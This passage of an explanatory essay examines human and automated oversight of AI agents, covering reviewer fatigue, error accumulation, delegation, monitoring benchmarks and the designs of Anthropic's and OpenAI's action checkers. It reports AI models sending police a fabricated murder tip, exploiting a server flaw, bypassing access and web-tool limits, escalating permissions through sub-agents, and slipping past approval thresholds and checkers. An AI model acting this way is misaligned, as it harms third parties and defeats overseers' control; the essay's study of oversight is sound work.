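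People also defer to unfair systems. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Their own biases also affected their decisions when the system was fair. Discrimination may be hard to catch partly because no single decision reveals the pattern, as with the professor's agent that kept declining meetings with students.

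### Rare errors, tired reviewers and lost skill

Reviewers get little reward for careful checking when errors are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that an alert reviewer stops 80% of harmful requests and 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 requests, she will stop about 51, and on average fewer than one of those stops will be justified. Nearly every time she acts on a suspicion, she delays good work and perhaps annoys a colleague. She will reasonably conclude that her suspicions are not worth acting on, and her catch rate will fall.

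One correct result may be enough to make people check an agent's work less carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure. When a correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may not hold in a larger sample.

Either fatigue or habit would produce the decline in Anthropic's trial. A break would help a tired reviewer, but a reviewer who has stopped noticing a familiar prompt may still overlook it the next morning.

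Skill declines more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating a process takes away operators' practice at running it by hand, yet leaves them responsible for taking over when the automation fails. They are then out of practice and facing an unusual situation, since the machine could have handled an ordinary one. Bainbridge also noted that even motivated people are bad at watching for events that hardly ever happen.

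Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who hand work to agents get less practice at it and lose the skill to judge it. They also come to rely on shortcuts, because monitoring is dull and the material is endless. Their approvals may then become training data. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of success, training can favour agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim, which makes careless approval even more likely.

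The best measurements of lost skill come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. Salerno and colleagues cite a programming experiment in which students with coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions, but this is little evidence that they had lost any skill.

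Losing skill matters because skill helps people catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, a company can't replace an accountant who understands invoices with someone who only knows the agent well.

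None of this evidence comes from tracking people over months of supervising agents to see whether they catch fewer mistakes. Over a single session, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants improved. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. Some said they had then started looking for traps. Practice may therefore make people better at oversight as long as they find out what they missed, but most people who approve an agent's actions never do.

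Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and reply that explanations require attention too and can make people trust a wrong answer more. Neither reply rules out improvement, but the second fits the findings of *Looks Fine to Me*, in which five participants didn't notice the defect even though their tests exposed it.

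The third objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on careless approvals could make matters worse. But worse reviewing doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If one action in 100 is harmful and the reviewer catches 17% of these, 83 harmful actions get through in every 10,000. If the agent improves to one harmful action in 1,000 and the bored reviewer now catches only 5%, about nine or ten get through. The company is better off unless it then gives the agent access to things where a mistake does more than about nine times as much harm. Companies tend to trust reliable agents with more, so Mitchell and colleagues' concern is strongest where an agent's powers grow faster than its reliability.

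### What helps reviewers

Giving reviewers better evidence has the most support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they had evidence that revealed it, and in 2 of the 36 where they didn't. Some of this gap must be due to skill, because better programmers think of better tests, so giving everyone the right test wouldn't raise everyone's success rate to 74%. The result still suggests that a company should spend less effort urging people to concentrate and more working out what would expose the likely errors.

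That evidence should be independent of the agent, as Jonas's phone call to the supplier was. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends screenshots or short video replays of what an agent did. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and they may make the same one if both read the same fraudulent email.

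Reviewing an agent's plan mostly prevents errors and does less to help people catch the remaining ones. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often when people supervised through plans, but those people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Whether participants stepped in also depended on recognising a risky moment while the agent was working, and an approved plan doesn't mark those moments. A plan also can't show what the agent has done, so the developers who treated it as a record were wrong to rely on it for that.

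Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known mistakes in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They did not test this on people who supervise agents, though Anthropic's trial used the same technique for measurement. Planting errors could also make reviewers more alert, because errors would be less rare. In the earlier example, the clerk checks 20 changes to bank details a month and one in 200 is wrong, so she sees a real error about once every ten months. One planted error a month would raise the share of bad changes she sees from 0.5% to about 5%.

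However, a company can't judge an individual clerk by a few planted errors. If she catches ten out of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and planting 20 errors at one a month takes more than a year and a half. The company would do better to pool the results and use them to judge its screens and procedures. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may be tempted to use it in performance reviews, and that people will adjust their work to score well on it.

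Rotation and breaks are sensible, but their benefit is probably limited. If a change of task fully restored Anthropic's testers to their early-session performance, they would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands. Rotation may do more to preserve skill, if people spend some of their time doing the work without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend this, but again there are no results yet for people who oversee agents.

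Approval steps can be designed to make people think before they approve. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs, which included having people decide before seeing an AI system's suggestion, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least. Writing down one's own view first seems well suited to the problem in the judgment-calls trial, because an analyst who has already written down how she would measure productivity can tell when the agent has changed her mind.

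The time friction takes depends on how often a company uses it. Adding a minute to each of the invoice agent's 20 monthly changes to bank details would take 20 minutes a month. Adding a minute to all 10,000 of its actions would take 167 hours, about twice as long as processing the invoices by hand, and the clerk would soon find a way to click through the added friction as well.

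## What changes when tasks get longer and agents more numerous?

An approval request shows a person one action at one moment. That works well enough for a single invoice, but many agents now run for hours, take thousands of steps and hand parts of the job to other agents. Some of the resulting harm comes from several actions combined, so a person could judge every request correctly and still miss it.

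*Seven Months In* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that people make about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work and the agent makes the rest. Over the seven months of the study, the share of sessions spent fixing bugs fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on operations, such as deploying and running software, rose from 14% to 21%. Anthropic estimates from a comparison with freelance job postings that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. The stakes probably rose too, because a deployment changes a system that people are using, while a bug fix usually stays in a draft until somebody accepts it.

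### Errors accumulate

If an agent makes a mistake on a share p of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 steps. The invoice agent takes ten steps per invoice and handles about 50 invoices a day, so it reaches 1,000 steps in two days. To reduce the chance of an error over those two days to 1%, its error rate would have to be a hundred times lower, or about one in 100,000 steps.

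The formula overstates the risk for agents that fix their own mistakes. A coding agent whose program crashes will usually notice and try again. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the chance that any error remains after 1,000 steps falls to about 10%. The formula is also wrong when mistakes come in groups. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice layout will misread every invoice from that supplier. If errors came ten at a time, with the same average number, 1,000 steps would give only about a 10% chance of any error, but a run with errors would contain ten.

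The same arithmetic applies to whole tasks. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of eight hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. If its chance of failing is the same for every minute of work, it would complete 90% of tasks that take a person 73 minutes and 99% of those that take about seven minutes. Real agents don't fail at such a steady rate, so these figures are rough. Still, an agent with an eight-hour horizon may be far from ready to run the accounts by itself for eight hours.

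### Small actions pass under the limit

An approval threshold has the same gap as a cap on single payments. If a company requires approval for any payment of $1,000 or more, an agent can make 100 payments of $900 and move $90,000 without approval. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to avoid the limit, for example if a supplier bills in weekly instalments or a fraudster who has learned the limit sends 100 small invoices. Even an honest and attentive approver can't prevent this, because she never receives a request.

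*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a real example in which the sums were trivial. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees pushed for them, and lost money over the month. A later version, with better models and a second agent as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, however, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Requiring human approval for actions worth more than $100 would probably have prevented the PlayStation giveaway, but not the discounts, which were too small to need approval.

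Disclosures add up, as spending does. Baum and colleagues imagine that the professor's correspondence agent forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen emails, the confidential draft is circulating far more widely than she would have allowed.

### Instructions fade over a long run

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a run exceeds that limit, the software running the model often replaces older messages with a summary, which can leave out a rule. Suppose the manager writes on Monday that the agent must have someone phone the supplier before it changes any bank details. By Wednesday, the rule may appear in the summary only as an instruction to "check" new bank details. The agent then compares the new details with the email and treats that as the check. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving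 the rule, the rule would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries.

An agent can also remember an instruction word for word but gradually change how it interprets it. A long history may make this worse. It seems to have done so for the model in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that continued despite signs that its target was real.

A rule is safest when it is stored where summarization can't change or remove it. Software can show the model the original wording before each step, which keeps the model from forgetting the rule, but the model may still reinterpret it. For the few rules that matter most, such as who may edit bank details, the company should rely on permissions that apply regardless of what the model remembers.

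### Agents that delegate

On large jobs, an agent often starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the work. Suppose the invoice agent starts one to find out why an invoice doesn't match its order, and passes on its own access to the company's records. The sub-agent finds an email with a new account number and enters it in the supplier's record. The manager had asked the first agent to pay invoices, and nobody had asked any agent to edit this record, but the sub-agent's login was valid and no alarm went off.

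Anthropic has looked for this kind of behaviour in its own models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model escalating permissions through sub-agents in less than 0.01% of its responses. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were exactly 0.01%, there would again be a 63% chance of at least one case in 10,000 responses, and a company with many agents gets through that many quickly.

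Delegation is safer if authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. The sub-agent that investigates a mismatch needs to read only one order and a few emails, and its access can expire when it reports back. Approvals should be passed on with their specific terms, because "sort out this supplier" leaves a sub-agent much more to interpret than "pay €4,200 to this account by Friday". The log also has to show which agent started which. Otherwise, whoever investigates a wrong payment can trace it only to the last agent in the chain, not to the person whose approval it was supposedly acting on.

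### How many agents can one person supervise?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who studied how people control several robots, proposed a simple formula for this, which they called fan-out:

number of agents = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time per check) + 1

If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and each check takes five, one person can supervise seven agents. She spends five minutes on each and returns to the first after 35 minutes, when it has worked alone for 30.

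This schedule works only if the agents finish at perfectly even intervals. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, each agent waits about eight minutes for her, according to a standard queueing calculation. About five of the seven agents are then working at any moment, instead of the six given by the formula, and she still has nothing to do for 18% of the day because the requests bunch together.

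She also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes another five minutes per check, she can keep only four agents busy instead of seven. The formula calculates how many agents she can keep busy, not whether she catches their mistakes. With seven agents, she would make 96 checks in an eight-hour day, and Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands once they had answered 50 requests.

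Better agents don't necessarily let one person oversee more of them. If each agent could run alone for five hours, one person could oversee 61 agents, but only if checking five hours of work took no longer than checking half an hour. If the time per check grows in proportion, to 50 minutes, one person can again oversee only seven.

Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August employees' interactive agents worked six hours for every hour the employees did. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees have responded by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents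 and building tools to keep track of them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of agent sessions in six months.

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, adds that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which leaves less time to respond to agents. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. That question seems important because an idle agent costs fairly little, and a company that treats idle agents as waste will push people to approve things faster.

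Wilmers and colleagues also found some reassuring evidence when they compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters produced much more code, and engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. The researchers acknowledge that the engineers weren't assigned to the two groups at random. People also reverse only the mistakes they find, and when there is more code per person, some mistakes will probably go unnoticed for longer.

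### Finding out months later

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. In an automated test, the model had to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model landed on a page about the murder, filled in the form for tips, and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

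The tip ended up as spam and no investigator followed it. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the delay was 81 days counted from the day of the tip. Had the tip been more convincing, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a nonexistent person or questioning a real one.

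In other unintended actions that Anthropic describes, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their web tool. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, also reports that a model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and these cases are much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. But it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

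Anthropic's search for the earlier break-ins helps show why discovery takes so long. Anthropic first had an agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but this left out a set in which the models had also been online. It found the omitted set, which included a break-in from January, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. The wider search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. That is a good result, although finding known cases again is an easier test than finding an unfamiliar one.

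Delayed detection is especially costly when an agent repeats its mistake. If the invoice agent makes two wrong payments of €100 every working day, a weekly inspection limits the loss to €1,000. If the errors went undetected for 81 calendar days, the loss would be about €11,600.

### Choices the agent didn't mention

Agents sometimes make choices that a supervisor needs to know about but don't mention them in an approval request or a summary. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, published in October 2026, to measure how well language models find such choices in software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the ranges below cover eight models.

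| Part | What the monitor has to find | Scores with the raw record | Scores with organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Behaviour that the software has but the written requirements never mention | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Behaviour that contradicts the requirements although all existing tests pass | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | The decision to which a real user later objected | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

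In one SpecGAP example, the requirements for a test of AI models omit how to score unanswered questions, and the scoring rule chosen can reverse the models' ranking. In a SilentSwap example, the requirements specify an exact match with the right answer, while the software also accepts answers that mean roughly the same. The software runs without crashing, but its final score no longer measures exact matches.

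The "organised evidence" comes from a program that sorts the record into linked episodes, such as a request, what the agent did about it and the response. The program uses no AI, so it can't make things up. It helped most of the models, though it helped less with the real sessions.

The monitors did worse on longer records. Sun and colleagues compared short, medium and long sessions for three of the models. The share of sessions in which a monitor pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for short sessions to 42% for long ones. Organising the evidence raised the figure for long sessions by about 11 percentage points. The long sessions typically ran to about 86,000 tokens, or roughly 65,000 words, and an agent that works for several days leaves a far longer record. The monitors didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better, and results on code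 may not carry over to invoices or email.

### Oversight set in advance

The main response to these difficulties is to shift the supervisor's effort to before and after the agent runs. Building on Sheridan's cycle of supervision, Baum and colleagues argue that the more a machine does by itself, the less anyone can monitor it without giving up the benefits of automation. Supervisors can still plan and instruct beforehand, and learn afterwards, without losing those benefits.

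Managers have always supervised people this way, but they get a lot of help that an agent's supervisor doesn't. A new employee learns unwritten rules from her colleagues, and her manager can learn something by asking whether she sees why something matters. Neither works reliably with an agent, so the supervisor has to write down much of what a good employee would pick up.

The rules consist of purposes, boundaries, considerations and conditions for asking. Baum and colleagues want them to include reasons and exceptions, since a closed list can't cover every case. For example, the professor's agent may normally decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. The model's instructions missed the police tip because they were mostly a list of forbidden acts, and submitting a form wasn't among them. Giving a reason, such as that the test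 must not create work for anyone outside the company, would have covered the tip and many other unforeseen acts, provided the model acted on that reason.

Many of the rules an agent should follow come from its supervisor's job. A professor has to supervise her students and a finance manager has to pay suppliers on time, whether or not they think to tell the agent. They may realise they left out a duty only when they see the agent ignoring it.

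Rules can require an agent to ask a human when it is uncertain, when the situation is unfamiliar or when the stakes are high. They can also require it to ask when the overall pattern of its actions drifts, which no single approval request would reveal. For example, the invoice agent could be required to stop and ask if small suppliers wait, on average, five days longer for payment than large ones.

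In this account, inspection lets the supervisor discover expectations she never wrote down, find cases her rules left open, and hear objections from people the agent has affected. Some inspection happens at the end of each stretch of work, and some at longer intervals, when patterns become visible. Reading individual records is a poor way to find these patterns. If 1% of decisions are wrong in some particular way, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of containing one. A table of average payment times by supplier size would quickly show the delays in paying small suppliers.

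All this requires a system that can accept reasons and exceptions, keep records that a busy person can use, and apply a changed rule without retraining. Baum and colleagues think that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on these features and the agent lacks them, organisations should wait before using it.

They distinguish four ways in which the arrangement fails:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with the invoice agent | Who has to answer |
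|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules leave out something important | Nobody wrote that small suppliers need prompt payment | The supervisor |
| Translation | The system can't put the rules into a form the agent can use | The settings accept a spending limit but no exceptions | The system's provider |
| Compliance | The agent breaks the rules while it runs | It edits a supplier's record despite a rule against it | The system's provider |
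| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's work with the rules | The monthly records go unread | The supervisor, or the provider if the records are unusable |

In these terms, the police tip began as a failure of specification, and the 81 days before anyone told the police look like a failure of inspection.

### Who answers when nobody was at fault?

Harm can also occur without any of the four failures. For example, a new kind of fraud might get through even though the supervisor wrote sensible rules and inspected the work, and the agent followed the rules. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer to the supplier by giving reasons for what she did. She may be able to show that her rules were right, or that they had a gap she couldn't reasonably have known about. She deserves blame only if she can show neither.

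The philosopher David Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that a person is answerable for a harm only if she had a chance to respond to the reasons against what she did, and nobody can respond to something unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that she had her chance earlier, when she decided what precautions to take. That reply is persuasive for harms her job requires her to guard against, such as paying the wrong person. It would be much less persuasive for harms that nobody in her position would think of guarding against, and the account does require her to answer only for harms within her role.

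The supervisor and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because one person's duty to explain doesn't reduce another's. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who has to pay.

Critics can object that this kind of control is an illusion, because rules and scheduled inspections look impressive but may change nothing. Baum and colleagues concede that oversight set in advance can become mere show. They reply that their requirements don't prevent this but make it easier to identify.

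Someone still has to check that the written rules control what the agent does, and the manager can do this with a fairly simple test. In a copy of the system with no access to the bank, she lowers the approval limit from $1,000 to $500 and submits an invoice for $700. If the agent pays without asking for approval, the written limit isn't controlling its payments. She can also check how often inspecting the agent's records has led to a new rule. If the agent has handled 12,000 invoices in a year and the rules are still the first draft, probably nobody is reading the records, since a first draft is unlikely to have covered every case.

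A more serious worry is that people may not be good at writing rules in advance. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical case and don't test it. In Yan's experiment with the travel assistant, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions than those who judged each action as it came up. They had only one simulated day, so this is better evidence about first drafts than about rules revised over months. It suggests that companies should expect the first draft to be bad and limit the agent's powers until they have revised it.

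The other objection concerns luck. If two managers write identical rules and only one of them meets the new fraud, it would seem unfair for her alone to have to answer for her rules. Baum and colleagues reply that both managers are answerable for what their agents do within their roles, however the cases turn out. Luck can affect only whether a manager's answer justifies the rules, excuses a gap in them or leaves the manager open to blame. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it.

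This works in principle, but after a loss the missing rule tends to look obvious. To be judged fairly, the manager needs a dated record of her rules and of what she knew when she wrote them. Careless managers also escape scrutiny when they are lucky, because nobody is likely to ask them for an explanation until something goes wrong. Regular inspection by someone else would help.

The account covers one supervisor and her agents, leaving out agents that negotiate with each other and supervision shared by several people. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a related "many hands" problem, in which responsibility for an agent is split between the companies that supply the model, build the system and deploy it. It is therefore much less clear who should write the rules or read the records when a chain of sub-agents crosses several companies.

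### Cumulative limits and checkpoints

Two practical measures address much of this problem, and neither requires the agent to have good judgement. The first is a limit on totals. If the agent can pay any one supplier at most $5,000 a month without approval, it can make five payments of $900, totalling $4,500, but must ask before making a sixth. Since a fraudster can pose as many suppliers, the company also needs a limit on total payments to all new accounts combined.

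If a spending limit applies per calendar month, the agent can pay $4,500 on the 31st and another $4,500 the next day. A rolling 30-day window would prevent this. Agents and their sub-agents must also share one running total. If ten agents each have their own, they can move $45,000 between them.

A company can count other things in the same way, such as deleted files, emails to outside addresses or declined meetings with students. Past volume is a reasonable guide to the limit. If the agent normally proposes 20 changes to bank details a month, it might have to stop at 30. A busy month will sometimes stop the agent unnecessarily, but a person can let it continue after one look at the whole list, which is worth doing anyway.

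The second measure is a checkpoint whenever the plan changes. When an agent drops its original approach, the supervisor has a decision to make and a new plan she can judge. Claude Code users, for example, reject plans far more often than single permission requests. Pausing every hour is simpler, but there may be nothing worth reviewing at that point.

Sun and colleagues added reviews of this sort to OpenAI's Codex. One looks for unresolved choices before the work starts, another examines changes of approach, and a third checks whether the evidence supports the final result. They tested the reviews on five research tasks based on problems that had occurred in practice. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service all passed because the agent was reusing saved responses and had never contacted the service. In another, an apparent improvement came from test material that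 had leaked into the training data. Codex disclosed none of the five problems without the reviews and all five with them. Five selected cases can't show how often the reviews would work, but an hourly pause could easily miss problems of this kind.

An agent may not notice that its plan has changed, or may consider the change unimportant. Ordinary software should therefore also trigger a pause when it detects signs such as the first use of a tool, a new recipient, a new sub-agent, a switch from reading to writing, or a run that has taken twice as many steps as planned.

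Checkpoints also limit how much work an agent does after a mistake before someone can catch it. If an agent goes wrong at a random point in a 1,000-step run and nobody looks until the end, the agent takes another 500 steps on average before anyone can notice. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the average is 50 if the reviewer always catches the mistake, and no more than about 150 if she has a 50% chance of catching it at each checkpoint.

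## Can other AI systems do the checking?

A person can't read thousands of steps taken by an agent, but another AI system can, and it doesn't get tired. Several developers of coding agents now use an automated checker, a second AI system or program that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Claude Code's version, "auto mode", has been the default for many users since 14 August 2026. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and checkers do much worse when the danger depends on details of the situation.

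### How auto mode works

When Claude proposes an action, fixed rules decide the easy cases. They allow Claude to read and search files, which changes nothing, and to edit files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. Users can add rules that allow or forbid particular actions. Auto mode ignores any permission broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the checker.

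A second model judges the remaining actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. It first decides quickly whether to block the action, and Anthropic tuned this step to err towards blocking. If it decides to block, it judges the action again, this time reasoning through it. It compares the action with more than twenty rules against things like mass deletion or sending internal data outside, then looks for exceptions and considers whether the user authorised the action. For example, "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

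If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. It usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if nobody is present.

Anthropic measured what the second judgement adds, using real actions by its employees' agents, real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and made-up data leaks.

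| | False stops among 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed among 52 overreaching actions | Missed among 1,000 invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both judgements | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second judgement prevents about 810 false stops in 10,000 actions, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The sample included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the checker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't cover overwriting the project's history.

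The limit of three blocks matters because each time a blocked agent tries another way, the checker has another chance to make a mistake. If the checker misses 17% of overreaching actions and judges each attempt independently, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through.

### OpenAI's checker

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can edit certain files and run commands but can't normally reach the internet. The checker judges only actions that would cross the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the checker, which allowed 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other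 three, so the user answered three requests instead of 720.

These numbers measure how often the checker interrupts people, not whether any of the 713 allowed actions were harmful. The checker denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions invented for a separate test. It never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so if a company put its supplier records there, changes to bank details would go unchecked.

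The two checkers also work from different evidence. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, its checker usually receives the results of earlier actions and can look up missing facts itself. This gives the checker more evidence but also exposes it to hostile text in web pages and emails. Suppose the invoice agent wants to save a new account number from a fraudster's email. A checker like Anthropic's receives the number without the email, so it can't tell where the number came from. A checker like OpenAI's can receive the email too, but the fraudster chose what it says. Neither has the independent evidence that Jonas gets by phoning the supplier.

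### What happened in real sessions

The commands in Anthropic's trial were staged, so the company also examined real work from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data, and had a model grade them on the severity scale described earlier. Serious harm (at least 7 out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

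This agrees with the trial, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode has 100 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If the systems flag 1,590 manual sessions but 4,170 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flag attempts that the checker blocked, the shares are again 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes.

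Users also chose their own mode. Some engineers switch to manual approval when they work on production systems, where serious harm is easier to do, and this would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people may have given auto mode longer tasks with more chances for something to go wrong, which would hide some of its benefit. And if the grading model has the same blind spots as the checker, it will miss the harm that the checker let through. Anthropic could settle much of this by assigning modes at random and having people grade a random sample of all sessions.

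Outside tests provide a little evidence about how well checkers work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. Anthropic's checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the checker, so the checker accounts for little of that result. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because attacks on that model succeeded 19% of the time without OpenAI's checker and about 6% with it.

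Without an AI checker, many users would not review actions carefully. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode is very probably an improvement for those users, but Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

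### What a person adds

Using both a checker and a person might seem safest. Anthropic's trial gives some idea of how much this would help, because people and the checker judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the checker stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. People refused 14.6% of the commands the checker blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, and the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The testers also had no checker to rely on, whereas a reviewer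 who knows that a checker has already allowed an action may look at it less carefully.

The asking rule shows when a human reviewer is still worth adding. In the earlier example of a $10,000 invoice, the expected loss was $10 per payment. If an AI checker stops 89% of bad payments, the expected loss falls to $1.10. A reviewer who catches 5.2% of the rest then saves less than six cents per payment, but her review costs $2.

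The same checker would cut the expected loss per change to bank details from €200 to €22. Maria, who catches 5% of fraudulent changes, would then save €1.10 per change. Jonas would save €17.60 if his phone calls still caught 80%, which is probably worth ten minutes of his time. These figures assume that the checker catches fraudulent changes as often as it catches clearly dangerous commands. It would probably do worse against a competent fraudster, and Jonas's calls would then save more.

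### Shared mistakes

A company could add a second AI checker instead of a person, but this helps less if both miss the same actions. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful actions that the two checkers miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

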